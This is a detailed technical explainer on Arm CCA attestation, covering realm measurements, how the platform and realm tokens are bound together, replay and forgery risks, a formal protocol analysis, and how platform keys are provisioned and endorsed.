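The order of the steps affects the RIM even when the finished realm is identical, so Arm requires the host and the realm's owner, or whoever checks the RIM for the owner, to agree on the order in advance. The size of the blocks in which the host declares memory probably matters too. A 2 MB range can be one block or 512 pages of 4 KB, so without a rule two honest hosts could reach different RIMs for the same image. Rust Digger's *realm vm*, a copy of one project's rules for building realms, calls for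 hypervisors to use the largest block that fits.

An owner who knows the image and the agreed steps can calculate the expected RIM without an Arm machine. If the value in the token differs, the owner cannot tell why from the RIM alone, because a different processor setting and a malicious kernel both produce an unfamiliar hash.

These calculations may need to change for newer firmware. In *RMMv2.0 implementation plan for TF-RMM*, Mathew (2026) announced a beta of version 2.0 of the RMM specification with breaking changes, and the CCA draft follows the claims in that beta. TF-RMM, the open-source reference implementation of the RMM, now loads measured pages through a new command, RMI_RTT_DATA_MAP_INIT (*RTT map/unmap flows*). An owner should recalculate reference values for each RMM version.

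### Measuring software after the realm starts

The RIM covers all the software in a realm only if the host loads everything before activation. Many virtual machines start with a small boot loader that reads a kernel from a disk the host controls. The REMs let the boot loader record which kernel it read.

All four REMs start at zero. Software in the realm passes a digest of up to 64 bytes to the RMM and names the register to extend. The RMM combines the digest with the register's current value, hashes the result and stores the hash in the register. There is no command to set a REM directly or return it to zero. The use of each register depends on the software, so the verifier needs the software's conventions to interpret the values.

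Suppose the owner's boot loader is in the measured memory. It reads the kernel into the realm, hashes it, extends the first register (REM 0) and only then starts it. The kernel does the same for the model server. The toy hash from the platform token's update example gives these values, if the kernel's plain hash is 20 and the model server's is 41:

| Event | Calculation | REM 0 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
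| The realm starts | None | 0 |
| The boot loader measures the kernel | 31 × 0 + 7 × 20 + 5 = 145 | 48 |
| The kernel measures the model server | 31 × 48 + 7 × 41 + 5 = 1780 | 34 |

Each value is the remainder after division by 97. If the host substitutes a kernel with the hash 21, the boot loader records that hash before the kernel runs, and the register becomes 55. The false kernel can then extend the register with 41, as if it had started the genuine model server, but this gives 57 instead of 34. With a real hash function, the false kernel would have no practical way to return the register to 34.

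The verifier's confidence in the model server depends on each earlier step. The RIM identifies the boot loader, and the verifier trusts that boot loader to measure the kernel correctly and that kernel to measure the model server. If the boot loader had a flaw that let it start a kernel without measuring it, REM 0 could contain the right value while the wrong kernel ran.

Ordinary guest software has been slow to support this. Mujawar (2023) proposed functions to read and extend REMs in EDK2, a widely used open-source boot firmware, in *Add interfaces to get/extend REMs*. Mujawar (2026) proposed similar functions for Linux in *Add helpers for Arm CCA measurement register operations*. The cover letter for those patches, *Add Arm CCA measurement register support*, describes a directory with a read-only file for the RIM and a read-write file for each REM. Writing to a REM file extends the register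 instead of replacing its value.

### How a Linux guest requests a token

Linux has a common interface for attestation reports from confidential virtual machines of different makes. A program with sufficient privileges creates a directory, writes the challenge to one file and reads the token from another:

```
cd /sys/kernel/config/tsm/report
mkdir request1
cat challenge.bin > request1/inblob
cat request1/outblob > token.cbor
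```

A third file, "generation", contains a counter that goes up whenever the request changes. A program can check the counter before and after to make sure no other program replaced the challenge in between.

When the program reads the output file, the kernel's Arm driver sends the challenge to the RMM with one command and collects the token with another. According to Arm, each call of the second command returns up to 4 KB, and a token can be longer. The kernel repeats the call until the RMM reports that the token is complete. If an interrupt pauses the work, the RMM returns "incomplete" and the kernel calls again. Each virtual processor can have only one token in progress, and a new request on that processor cancels the old one.

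The challenge field is always 64 bytes. If a verifier sends less, the guest fills the rest with zeros, and the verifier must expect those zeros in the token. Arm recommends at least 32 bytes of unique data.

The RMM copies the challenge into the token without interpreting it, so software in the realm can use the field for more than a nonce. For example, the software can generate a fresh key pair, hash the verifier's nonce with the new public key using SHA-512, and submit the 64-byte result as the challenge. The key service repeats the hash and then encrypts the model's decryption key to that public key, so the host can carry the messages but can't read the reply.

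### Two tenants with the same image

Two companies, A and B, rent realms from the same operator and boot the same public image. At startup, the image's model server reads a configuration file that lists who may send prompts. The host uses the same settings for both realms, so they have the same RIM. If company A's key service checks only the RIM, it might release A's model to a realm that takes its configuration from B.

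According to Rust Digger's document, the personalisation value is meant to tell apart virtual machines with the same RIM, and it is zero unless the user sets it. Because the RMM reports this value separately, both companies can keep the same reference value for the image.

The host passes the personalisation value to the RMM, so a label such as "company A" offers no protection, because a dishonest host can put the same label on B's realm. A hash of A's configuration file is more useful, provided that the image's software checks it. The software can request a token, read the personalisation value from it, hash the configuration file that the host delivered and stop if the hash differs from the value. The RIM covers this software, so A's key service can reasonably treat the check as done.

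The host then has few useful ways to lie. If it gives A's realm a different value, A's key service rejects the token. If it combines A's value with B's file, the software stops. The host can still start two realms with A's value and A's file, so the personalisation value doesn't identify a single running realm. The fresh key pair in the challenge identifies the realm for as long as the private key stays inside it.

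### Weights that arrive after the start

In the running example, the realm can attest itself and decrypt the model's weights only after it starts. The RIM is fixed by then, so it can't include the weights. The host can't load them as measured pages either, because once the realm is active, the RMM rejects the command for doing so and wipes any page the host adds.

The developer may not need a measurement of the weights, because if the encryption also detects tampering, a file that the host has altered will fail to decrypt. But a customer who sends prompts to the model may want proof that the server runs the advertised version. The RIM can't provide this proof, since it is the same for every set of weights.

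To provide that proof, the model server can hash the decrypted weights, extend a second register (REM 1) with the hash, and request a new token with the customer's nonce. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, so hashing it at 2 GB a second takes 70 seconds. The register won't reflect later changes to the weights unless the server measures them again.

### Software that an attacker takes over later

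Suppose an attacker takes control of the model server by sending a malformed request that exploits a bug. The attacker's code never passes through the boot loader or the kernel's measuring step, so the RIM and all four REMs don't change. If the attacker gains enough privilege to use the report interface, the RMM will sign a new token with a new nonce, and the token will look exactly like one from an uncompromised realm. No claim identifies which program inside the realm requested the token.

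A realm can limit the damage by closing a register. The key service releases the decryption key only if REM 0 has the value 34, as in the toy example. Once the kernel has the key, it extends REM 0 with an agreed marker, say 1, before letting the model server accept requests. The register now holds 96, and no later software can bring it back to 34, so an attacker who takes over the server cannot use a new token to fetch the key again. This doesn't protect a copy of the key still in memory or the decrypted weights.

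### Measuring several realms as a group

A larger application may put its model, its network code and its other tools in separate realms. Because the RMM keeps realms out of one another's memory, realms have to encrypt their messages and pass them through memory that the host can read. Changing the RMM is enough to relax this rule.

*CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) modifies the RMM so that realms that have attested each other can share protected memory, which the host and all other realms cannot access. Communicating this way took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than sending encrypted messages through the host's memory. Sharing one language model between two realms reduced the system's memory use by 16.6% to 44.4%. The paper gives the growth in firmware size as 6% in one place and 4% in another.

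In CAEC, each realm decides whether to share with its partner based on the partner's attestation. A partner with the right measurements could still be compromised later and leak what it receives.

In *Sharing is caring*, Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) restrict where a realm can send data, so that confidentiality depends less on the realm's software. Their system, MICA, also extends the RMM. After starting, a realm uploads a policy that lists the memory it may share, the realms it may share with and how it may contact the host. The RMM checks the policy against those of the other realms in the group and terminates the realm if they conflict. Otherwise the RMM enforces the policy from then on, and the realm can't change it.

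The RMM also extends a REM with a digest of the accepted policy. Putting the policy in the initial measurement instead would create a circular dependency. A policy can identify a partner by a hash of the partner's initial attestation report, so if two realms named each other this way, neither report could be completed before the other.

One of the test applications runs an AI agent, a language model and a network gateway in three separate realms. Only the gateway can reach the outside world. An attacker who takes over the agent can read the data it handles but can send that data only to the model and the gateway. The gateway's software has to be trustworthy, and the design does not stop leaks through timing or other side effects of the processor's operation.

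A verifier can ask for a group report, which contains the standard attestation and the policy of every connected realm and shows which channels are active. Al Sadi and colleagues measured the costs on a small development board that approximates CCA's performance, because processors with CCA were not yet widely available:

| Item | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Starting a realm | 2% to 4% longer |
| Uploading and checking a policy | About 1.5 seconds |
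| Attesting two realms together | 246 ms, about 34% longer than for one realm |
| Attesting three realms together | 598 ms, about three times as long as for one realm |
| Report size | About 35% larger for two realms, 60% larger for three |
| RMM source code | 3,723 more lines, or 7% |

The time rises steeply from two realms to three because the prototype searches its whole table of shared pages, and the search time grows with the square of the table's size. The researchers expect a better index to help. Most applications would request a group report only before they release secrets, so even 598 ms would be a small part of the startup time.

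MICA changes the meaning of a REM, which in standard CCA records only what the guest's software submitted. On a server with the standard RMM, a realm could extend a REM with the digest of a strict policy that nothing enforces. A verifier that sees the digest must therefore also check the RMM's measurement in the platform token and confirm that the platform and realm tokens came from the same machine.

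## How the two tokens are bound together

Suppose the server's operator wants the developer's decryption key without running the developer's image. The operator starts its own small realm on a genuine CCA server, requests a CCA token, keeps the platform token and discards the realm token. It then writes a new realm token on a laptop, using the RIM the key service expects and the challenge the service sent. It generates a key pair, puts the public key into the token and signs the token with the private key.

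Each token would pass a signature check on its own. The HES signed the platform token. The realm token contains the public key for checking its own signature (claim 44237), and here the operator chose that key. A valid realm signature therefore proves only that the signer holds the matching private key.

The verifier therefore needs the tokens to be linked in a way the operator cannot forge. The work-in-progress draft by Frost and colleagues puts this link in the platform token's nonce, using either a "delegated" or a "direct" model. The reference profile uses the delegated model.

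### The delegated model

In the delegated model, the HES supplies the RMM with a signing key of its own, the realm attestation key (RAK):

1. When the RMM starts, the HES derives the RAK pair and transfers it to the RMM over a trusted channel.
2. The RMM hashes the public half and requests a platform token, with this hash as the challenge.
3. The HES puts the hash in the nonce claim, adds the platform's other claims and signs them with the platform key.
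4. When a realm requests a token, the RMM fills in the realm's claims, including the verifier's challenge and the public half of the RAK, and signs them with the private half.
5. The RMM packages the two tokens and returns them to the realm.

The verifier hashes the public key in the realm token and compares the result with the nonce in the platform token. With the toy hash from the earlier examples, a RAK of 20 gives (7 × 20 + 5) mod 97 = 48, so the platform token's nonce is 48. If the operator substitutes its own key, with the value 33, the hash is 42 instead of 48, so the verifier rejects the pair.

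The draft requires every verifier to make this comparison. If the values match, the verifier can trust the RAK without a certificate, because the HES has signed the RAK's hash. The verifier can rely on the realm token's signature only if this check succeeds.

Claim 44240 in the realm token names the hash function for the comparison. The verifier has to read this name before it can trust the realm token, so it should accept only hash functions on its own list of strong ones. Otherwise, a forger could name a weak hash function and look for another key with the same hash as the real one.

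### How the HES derives the key

The reference firmware has a "delegated attestation" service for this, which supplies the platform token and derives the RMM's key. Trusted Firmware-A's *Runtime Security Subsystem (RSS)* describes the service, using an older name for the Runtime Security Engine.

The RMM reaches this service through BL31, the firmware in the Root world. Arm's *AP - RSE Attestation Service* describes reference designs in which four message channels connect the main processor to the engine, one for each world, and attestation requests use the Root channel. BL31 therefore handles the private half of the RAK on its way to the RMM. This adds little risk, because Root code can read the RMM's memory anyway.

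The engine derives the key from a secret seed, which the factory put into the chip, and a hash of the firmware measurements. It returns only the private half, so the RMM calculates the public half and hashes it. When the RMM sends that hash back to request a platform token, the engine compares it with the key it derived, so even a caller that reached the service could not obtain a platform token for its own key pair.

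If the server reboots with the same firmware, the engine derives the same RAK. Booting with a different RMM changes the measurements and therefore the key. Two chips with the same firmware have different keys as long as each has its own seed, so a host cannot combine the platform token of a patched server with a realm token from an unpatched one.

An RMM with a security flaw might leak its RAK, but the leaked key cannot be used to work out the key that the engine will derive for the repaired version. The leaked key matches only platform tokens that list the flawed RMM, and a verifier can reject those by removing that RMM from its reference values.

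This derivation comes from the reference firmware. Version 03 of the draft requires only that the HES derive the key pair and does not list the inputs, so another vendor's chip might generate a random RAK at each boot.

### The direct model

In the direct model, the RMM has no signing key, so it leaves the realm's claims unsigned. When a realm requests a token, the RMM assembles these claims, including the verifier's challenge, and sends a hash of the whole set to the HES. The HES uses the hash as the platform token's nonce and signs that token. The verifier hashes the realm claims it received and checks that the result equals the nonce.

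One signature now protects both tokens. If the operator changes any bit of the RIM, the challenge or the personalisation value, the hash no longer matches. The operator also can't substitute a platform token from another request, because its nonce matches only the realm claims from that request.

In the direct model, the realm part has no public key claim (44237) or public key hash algorithm claim (44240), because there is no realm attestation key (RAK). Frost and colleagues require a different profile name for the platform token and a different value for the realm's entry in the package, so that a verifier does not look for a realm signature. They have not yet defined such a profile, and the draft's example of a direct token is still a placeholder. A vendor that chose this model would also have to specify which hash function covers the claim set, because claim 44240, which names the function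 in the delegated model, is absent.

### Signing load and key exposure

| | Delegated model | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
| What protects the realm claims | The RMM's signature, made with the RAK | The HES's signature, through the hash in the nonce |
| Work for the HES | One signature when the RMM starts | One signature for every token |
| Signing key in the RMM's memory | The RAK | None |
| Where the verifier's challenge appears | In the realm token only | In the realm claims, and through their hash in the platform token |
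| Profile | The reference profile | A separate one |

The delegated model takes work away from the HES, which every realm on the server shares. Suppose 500 realms restart after a power cut and the HES takes 20 milliseconds to make a signature. In the direct model, the last realm waits ten seconds for its token. If every realm then requests a new token once a minute, the HES spends a sixth of its time signing. In the delegated model the HES signs once, and the RMM signs the 500 realm tokens on the main processor, where several cores can work at the same time. (The 20 milliseconds is an assumption, as the draft gives no timings.)

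The drawback is a second private key, the RAK, which sits in the RMM's memory on the main processor. That memory is more exposed than the HES, where the platform key stays in both models. According to Islet, an open-source project that has built its own RMM, the HES can be a dedicated microcontroller that shares no critical resources with the main processor. Firmware on the main processor then cannot read the HES's secrets or change its boot measurements.

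In the delegated model, if a flaw lets an attacker read the RMM's memory once, the attacker can copy the RAK and the current platform token. The attacker can then use a laptop to answer any challenge with a token for any RIM, and these tokens pass the binding check. Rebooting the server with the same firmware doesn't help if the HES derives the same RAK again.

In the direct model, the same flaw reveals no signing key. To get a false token, the attacker would have to take control of a server's RMM and use it to send false claims to that server's HES, once for each challenge. This is still a serious attack, but it ends when the operator replaces the RMM or switches the server off.

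Implementers seem to have accepted the tradeoff. Islet, which follows version 1.0 of Arm's RMM specification, and Arm's reference implementation both use the delegated model.

### How fresh is the platform token?

In the delegated model, only the realm token contains the verifier's challenge. The platform token's nonce stays the same for as long as the RAK does.

Suppose a server boots at nine on Monday and the HES signs a platform token with the lifecycle state 0x3003, "secured". At two on Thursday, the key service sends its challenge and receives a CCA token. The RMM must have signed the realm token after that challenge, but the platform token could date from Monday. If an earlier boot used the same firmware and derived the same RAK, the platform token could even date from that boot, because it contains no date or boot seed.

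The draft gives two accounts of when the HES makes the platform token. In its section on run-time behaviour, the RMM obtains the token when a realm makes a request. In its section on binding, which describes the reference implementation, the RMM obtains the token once, as it starts. A verifier can't tell which happened, because the nonce is the same in both cases. Requesting a new platform token for every realm request would give the HES as much work as the direct model, but wouldn't prove to the verifier that the token was new.

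The platform token's age doesn't matter while the platform stays the same. But if the RMM keeps one platform token from startup, several kinds of change can make it out of date.

A live firmware update extends a measurement in the HES, but the stored token still has the old value. In the earlier toy example, the verifier would see 91 instead of 7 and would appraise an RMM that no longer runs. After an update, the RMM needs a new platform token. It probably also needs a new RAK, because if the HES derives the key again from the changed measurements, the hash of the old RAK will fail the HES's check.

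A token made at startup can't list a memory device attached later, so a platform that uses the platform extension claim (2404) has to make new tokens as its hardware changes.

The most serious case is debugging. In state 0x4000, a debugger may be able to read the RAK from the RMM's memory. Suppose an operator with permission to enable debugging first saves a platform token from the "secured" state. If the HES derives the RAK only from the seed and the firmware measurements, the key is the same in both states. The operator can then read the key with the debugger, sign a realm token containing the current challenge, and attach the saved platform token. The signatures, the binding and the lifecycle claim would all look correct.

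A chip designer can prevent this by including the lifecycle state in the key derivation, or by having the HES withhold the key during debugging. Version 03 of the draft requires neither. A developer who depends on the lifecycle claim should ask the chip vendor how the RAK changes between states.

The direct model avoids much of the problem. The hash in the platform token covers the verifier's challenge, so the HES must have signed after the challenge arrived. If the HES also reads the lifecycle state and measurements when it signs, those claims are as recent as the signature.

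The draft lets a verifier use a periodically changing epoch ID instead of a nonce. The epoch ID can be 8 to 64 bytes long, but the draft requires the realm nonce to be exactly 64 bytes, so a shorter epoch ID needs padding. In the delegated model, an epoch ID has the same limitation as a nonce because it also appears only in the realm token.

### The sample token, piece by piece

The draft's appendix contains a complete CCA token for the delegated model. The outer package follows the Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW), a general IETF format for carrying attestation messages. In the shortened version below, double angle brackets mark a byte string that contains CBOR data.

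```
907({
  0xACCA: [                        / platform token /
    263,                           / content type /
    << 18([
      h'A1013822',                 / protected header: ES384 /
      {},                          / unprotected header: empty /
      << {
        10: h'0D22E08A...4EA2D711',     / hash of the RAK /
        ...                             / nine more claims /
      } >>,
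      h'31D04D52...'               / signature, 96 bytes /
    ]) >>
  ],
  0xACD1: [                        / realm token /
    263,
    << 18([
      h'A1013822',
      {},
      << {
        10: h'6E86D6D9...',             / verifier's challenge /
        44237: h'A4010220...',          / the RAK, 107 bytes /
        44240: "sha-256",               / how to hash the RAK /
        ...                             / six more claims /
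      } >>,
      h'580B1DEA...'               / signature, 96 bytes /
    ]) >>
  ]
})
```

Tag 907 marks the package as a CCA token. The package holds a map with two entries, labelled 0xACCA (44234 in decimal) and 0xACD1 (44241). Each entry is a pair made up of the number 263 followed by a COSE_Sign1 envelope. The number is the registered code for a signed EAT in CBOR, so general-purpose software can recognise the contents without Arm-specific support. The envelope has the same four parts as the miniature example in the first section.

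The whole token is 2,147 bytes long, and the wrapper accounts for only 24 of them.

To check the binding, a verifier hashes the 107 bytes of claim 44237 with SHA-256 and compares the result with the 32-byte value in the platform token that begins 0D22E08A. Those bytes are a CBOR map that gives the key's type, its curve (P-384) and two 48-byte coordinates. The same map has more than one valid CBOR encoding, for example with its entries in a different order, and each encoding has a different hash. The verifier should therefore hash the bytes as they arrived rather than decode the key and re-encode it.

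No signature covers the 24 bytes of the wrapper. If an attacker on the path relabels the entries or swaps in a platform token from another server, the verifier's checks will fail. The only substitution the checks would not detect is an older platform token for the same RAK, as in the debugging case.

The appendix also prints both private keys so that programmers can reproduce the example, which means anyone can sign new tokens with them. A programmer who loads the sample platform key into a verifier for testing has to remove it before using the verifier in production.

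### Older and newer formats

A verifier may receive tokens in an older format. The test code for Arm virtual machines proposed in *Add a library to verify tokens using the QCBOR library* (Toth-Pal, 2023) expects tag 399 instead of 907. Both formats use the same entry numbers, but the contents of the entries differ.

| | Older format | Version 03 of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outer tag | 399 | 907 |
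| First three bytes | d9 01 8f | d9 03 8b |
| Entry labels | 44234 and 44241 | 44234 and 44241 |
| Contents of an entry | The signed token as a byte string | A pair: the code 263 and the signed token |
| Platform profile, when present | tag:arm.com,2023:cca_platform#1.0.0 | tag:arm.com,2024:cca_platform#2.0.0 |
| Realm profile, when present | tag:arm.com,2023:realm#1.0.0 | tag:arm.com,2024:realm#2.0.0 |

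A program that expects a byte string in each entry will fail on the newer pairs, even though it finds the right labels. Toth-Pal's code also differs in smaller ways. It accepts extensible measurements of 32 or 64 bytes but not 48, so it would reject a realm that uses SHA-384. Its list of realm claims has no profile. Its function for opening a signed envelope copies out the signature without checking it, which may be enough to test the format but not for a verifier.

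A verifier that supports both formats can use the outer tag to decide how to unpack the token. The tag isn't signed, so the verifier should then read the profile inside the signed platform token to decide what the claims mean.

Parts of the draft do not yet reflect changes made elsewhere in it. Its request to IANA lists 907 as a claim number, although the token uses it as a CBOR tag. The request also describes the two entries as byte strings, as in the older format. The section on backward compatibility is mostly a note that it still needs to be written, with a remark that version 1.0 is "theoretical". This may mean that the editors know of no products that use version 1.0, but open-source implementations exist, so a verifier's developer should expect such tokens at least in testing.

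### A formal analysis of the protocol

In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2024) used software to look for attacks on the attestation protocols of CCA and its Intel counterpart, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). They covered key provisioning and server initialisation as well as the exchange between the server and the verifier.

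Their tool, ProVerif, works on an abstract model of what each party in a protocol sends and checks. In the model, an attacker can read, block, replay and alter any message on an insecure channel, but cannot break the cryptography itself. ProVerif tries to prove that a security property holds whatever the attacker does, or to find a sequence of messages that violates it. Because the model is abstract, a proof does not rule out programming errors or timing leaks.

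Sardar (2024), presenting the work, listed four main security properties:

- Integrity: the verifier accepts only evidence that the attester really produced.
- Freshness: the verifier does not accept replayed evidence.
- Confidentiality: the attacker never learns the private attestation keys.
- Authentication: the verifier is dealing with the attester it believes it is dealing with.

*Towards Formal Verification of Attested TLS* (Sardar, Niemi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. The TDX rows differ in the "trusted computing base", the set of components that the user has to trust.

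| What the model covered | Integrity | Freshness | Confidentiality | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA platform token | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| CCA realm token | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| TDX, with the trusted components Intel named | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| TDX, with the trusted components the researchers proposed | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The freshness result for the platform token fits the delegated model, in which that token contains nothing from the verifier. An attacker can replay the platform token, but cannot use it to forge a realm token without the RAK. The practical risk is that the verifier receives out-of-date information about the platform, as in the cases of debugging and live updates.

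The authentication failure affects both CCA tokens. In their summary, Sardar and Niemi describe it as a lack of server authentication and give misconfiguration as an example of how it could matter. Suppose the developer rents identical realms in two data centres and means to send a key to the first. If a configuration error or a dishonest network directs the request to the second, the returned token is genuine and has the expected RIM. The fresh key pair described in the previous section ensures that only the realm that answered can read the reply, but it doesn't show that this is the realm the developer meant.

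A common remedy is to combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections, since TLS can authenticate a server by name. But Sardar and colleagues examined RA-TLS, a widely used version of this combination from Intel, and warned of possible replay attacks. Sardar (2026) has since pointed to further work on such protocols, titled *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*.

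Intel changed its documentation after the researchers reported the TDX result. According to Sardar, it published a corrected white paper in 2023 at the same web address as the 2021 original, so old references now lead to the new text. The failure appeared only when the model included initialisation, which earlier work had left out, as Sardar and colleagues point out in their abstract.

There was no comparable exchange with Arm, because some of the people behind CCA's attestation took part in the research. Simon Frost and Shale Xiong worked at Arm, and Frost and Thomas Fossati are editors of the CCA token draft. Their involvement makes the model more likely to match the design, but it also means the analysis was not independent. The finding has not changed the reference design. Version 03 of the draft, more than two years later, still puts the verifier's challenge only in the realm token.

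The CCA proofs also depend on two assumptions named in *SoK: Attestation in Confidential Computing*, an earlier presentation of the work by Sardar, Fossati and Frost. The first is that a secure channel carries the RAK between the HES and the RMM. In Arm's reference firmware that channel passes through BL31, so the assumption fails if an attacker controls BL31. The second is that the verifier already has the correct public half of the platform key. An attacker who could make the verifier accept a different key could sign a platform token for their own RAK, and the binding check would pass.

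## How the platform key is tied to the chip vendor

A forger can write and sign a platform token on a laptop, like the realm token in the previous section. Before concluding that a genuine Arm chip made the signature, a verifier has to accept four things about the key:

- Nobody obtained a copy of the private half when the factory created or installed it.
- The private half has never left the HES.
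- An endorser with the authority to do so has vouched for the public half.
- Nobody has revoked the key since.

The verifier can check the last two against its own records. It can't check the first two from outside, because a copied key makes the same signatures as the original. For those, the verifier has to rely on the chip's design and on what happened in the factory.

### Loading secrets in the factory

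Arm leaves the provisioning process to each vendor and sets conditions for the result. Before loading any secrets, the factory has to lock the chip so that it runs only authorised firmware and its debug ports can't expose the secrets. The secrets go into tamper-resistant on-chip storage that only the HES can read, and a second lock then makes them permanent. Arm does not say how much tamper resistance is enough.

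Trusted Firmware-M, the reference firmware for PSA devices, also includes the firmware for Arm's Runtime Security Engine. That design starts from three secrets:

| Secret | Which chips share it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in key (KRTL) | All chips made from the same circuit design | It is part of the circuit |
| Group unique key (GUK) | A group of chips with the same security properties | The chip maker generates and loads it |
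| Hardware unique key (HUK) | None | Each chip generates its own at random |

Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE provisioning* describes how they get into the chip:

1. The factory puts the blank chip into test or production mode. In test mode, the built-in key reads as zero, so test work can't reveal it.
2. The factory loads an encrypted bundle through a debugger. The bundle holds the GUK, other keys and a small program.
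3. The chip resets into a secure provisioning mode, which turns off debugging of the engine and gives it access to the built-in key.
4. The engine uses the built-in key to decrypt the bundle and check that it is authentic, then runs the program. The program generates the HUK with the chip's random number generator and writes the secrets to memory that accepts each value only once.
5. The chip restarts, and the device maker can load a second bundle. After another restart, the chip enters normal service and accepts no more bundles.

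Arm has since overhauled this code, and version 2.2.0 of Trusted Firmware-M contains the new flow. According to the old page, the build tools did not yet encrypt the bundles, so the secrecy of the GUK then depended on the factory alone.

The source code comes with a dummy GUK, which Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE integration guide* says the vendor must replace. If a vendor forgot to replace it and derived its platform keys from it, anyone who downloaded the source code would have the secret used to derive those keys.

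### Deriving the platform key

The draft by Frost and colleagues lets each implementer decide how to derive the platform key. According to Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE key management*, software never reads the HUK or the GUK in the reference design. At each boot, a hardware controller checks the stored keys and sends them over a private connection to a key store. Software can use the key store's hardware slots but can't read them. A second private connection carries the key from there to an encryption accelerator, which holds it in a register that software can't read either.

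The controller's check works because a bit in this memory can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The factory records how many zeros each key contains. For example, the key 10110010 has four zeros, and any change an attacker makes to it will leave three or fewer. The attacker can't lower the recorded count to match, because lowering a binary number always requires changing at least one 1 to a 0.

Early boot code then has the accelerator derive a seed for the platform key. In outline:

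```
seed        = KDF(HUK or GUK, fixed label, state of the engine at boot)
private key = an elliptic-curve key computed from the seed
public key  = the point on the curve that matches the private key
```

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret into others that do not reveal it. Once the boot code has the seeds it needs, it disables the HUK and GUK until the next reset, so an attacker who takes over firmware the engine runs later can't derive more keys from them.

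Trusted Firmware-M describes the key derivation function as based on RSA, but the same page limits the accelerator to the AES cipher. Islet's *Sealing Key Derivation* describes it as the counter mode function from the US standard NIST SP 800-108, built on AES and SHA-256, so "RSA" is almost certainly a mistake for "AES".

The platform key probably has less protection than the secrets it is derived from. An AES accelerator can't make an elliptic-curve signature, so other parts of the engine, most likely including its firmware, have to handle the private key at least briefly. If so, a serious flaw in that firmware could leak the platform key without exposing the HUK or the GUK.

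When a vendor endorses a platform key, it also vouches for parts of the chip that no measurement covers, including the HES's first boot code. Nothing runs before this code, so nothing can measure it. Arm's security model treats it as a fixed property of the hardware, which the verifier infers from the key.

### One key per chip or one per group

Sources disagree on whether the platform key comes from the GUK or the HUK. The integration guide and *Runtime Security Engine*, a page on Arm's server reference designs, name the GUK. The source code uses the HUK, with a comment that the specification contains a typo. In May 2025 Takekazu Tabata of Fujitsu, which was developing a CCA server processor called MONAKA, asked on the project's mailing list which was right.

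Raef Coles of Arm replied that the key can be either shared by a group of chips or unique to one chip. Arm's security model recommends a group key for privacy, because a key unique to one chip lets anyone who sees two tokens tell that they came from the same server. But an attacker who extracts a shared key from one chip can forge tokens for every chip in the group. Coles said that a key for each chip has better security properties. It goes against Arm's recommendation but is acceptable under the security model.

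For a fleet of 10,000 servers in one group, the choice has these effects:

| | Key from the GUK | Key from the HUK |
|---|---|---|
| Different platform keys | 1 | 10,000 |
| What a token reveals | The group | The individual chip |
| Servers an attacker can impersonate with one stolen key | 10,000 | 1 |
| Servers that fail attestation if the vendor revokes that key | 10,000 | 1 |
| Could the factory compute the private key? | Yes, from the GUK | No, if the chip kept its HUK to itself |

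The last row concerns whether anyone could have copied the key. Arm allows the GUK to exist outside the chip briefly during provisioning, but nobody may keep it. Anyone who copied it during that time could later compute the platform key of every chip in the group. Arm forbids collecting the HUK at all.

Frost and colleagues define the Instance ID as the identifier of the signing key and also suggest using it to tell individual platforms apart. That doesn't work with a group key, because if 10,000 servers share a key, they also share an Instance ID.

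A realm attestation key (RAK) unique to one chip would identify the server even if the platform key were shared, because the RAK's public half appears in every realm token. The previous section assumed that each chip had its own seed for the RAK, but according to Arm's reference-design page, the seed comes from the GUK. If so, two servers in a group that run the same firmware would derive the same RAK.

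Deriving the platform key from the HUK and the RAK from the GUK loses the privacy of a group key but keeps part of its risk. Suppose an attacker steals the RAK from one server and the vendor revokes that server's platform key. The attacker can still attach tokens signed with the stolen RAK to a platform token from any other server in the group with the same firmware, and the binding check will pass.

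The reference firmware reduces the debugging risk described in the previous section. Trusted Firmware-M's *Delegated Attestation Service Integration Guide* lists the device lifecycle among the inputs used to derive the RAK, so the RAK changes when the lifecycle state changes. However, the engine's own lifecycle has only four states: chip manufacture, device manufacture, normal service and return to the manufacturer. None of them corresponds to debugging the RMM, so it is unclear whether debugging it changes the RAK.

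### Getting the public key out of the factory

If each chip has its own platform key, the vendor needs the public half from every chip it makes. In the method Coles described to Tabata, the engine outputs its public key during provisioning, along with a short authentication tag that it computes with a key derived from the built-in key. The vendor checks the tag and adds the public key to a database of valid chips. When Tabata asked again in July 2025, the public source code did not yet include this step, and Coles expected to publish it soon.

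The tag shows that the public key came from a chip of that design, or from someone who has extracted the built-in key. All chips of the design share that built-in key, and replacing it requires a new version of the chip. Anyone with the built-in key could generate a key pair on a laptop and, with access to the factory's data, register the pair as belonging to a chip.

Tabata suggested signing the public key with a key derived from the GUK instead. Coles saw an advantage in this because a chip maker can switch to a new GUK without changing the silicon. But the engine uses the GUK at every boot, which gives an attacker unlimited chances to measure the engine's power consumption and work out the key. The built-in key, by contrast, is available only during provisioning, and a counter limits its use.

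Arm says nobody should enrol a chip with a verifier until the chip is in the "secured" state. Under Coles's method, the public key leaves the chip before the chip reaches that state, so the vendor should withhold the record from verifiers until the chip has passed its final lock.

### Raw public keys

In the reference profile, an endorser gives the verifier each platform's public key in advance, along with its Implementation ID and Instance ID. When a token arrives, the verifier reads the two IDs, looks up the key and checks the signature.

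The verifier has to read the IDs before it can trust them, but a forger can't exploit this. If the forger copies the IDs of a genuine server, the verifier looks up that server's key and the forged signature fails the check. If the forger invents IDs, the verifier finds no record of them.

Anyone who can add a record to the registry can pass off a laptop as a genuine chip. The formal proofs in the previous section rest on the assumption that nobody does this.

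### Certificate chains

A vendor can instead vouch for each platform key with an X.509 certificate chain. The vendor then has to use a different profile name to signal this to verifiers.

Frost and colleagues recommend putting the chip's certificate in the unprotected header of the platform token. The other certificates can go there or in an extra entry in the outer package. The token's signature doesn't cover any of these certificates, but each certificate has its own signature. The protected header contains a hash of the chip's certificate, so an attacker can't swap in a different one.

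The verifier may not need the Implementation ID or the Instance ID to check the chain, though both claims remain in the token.

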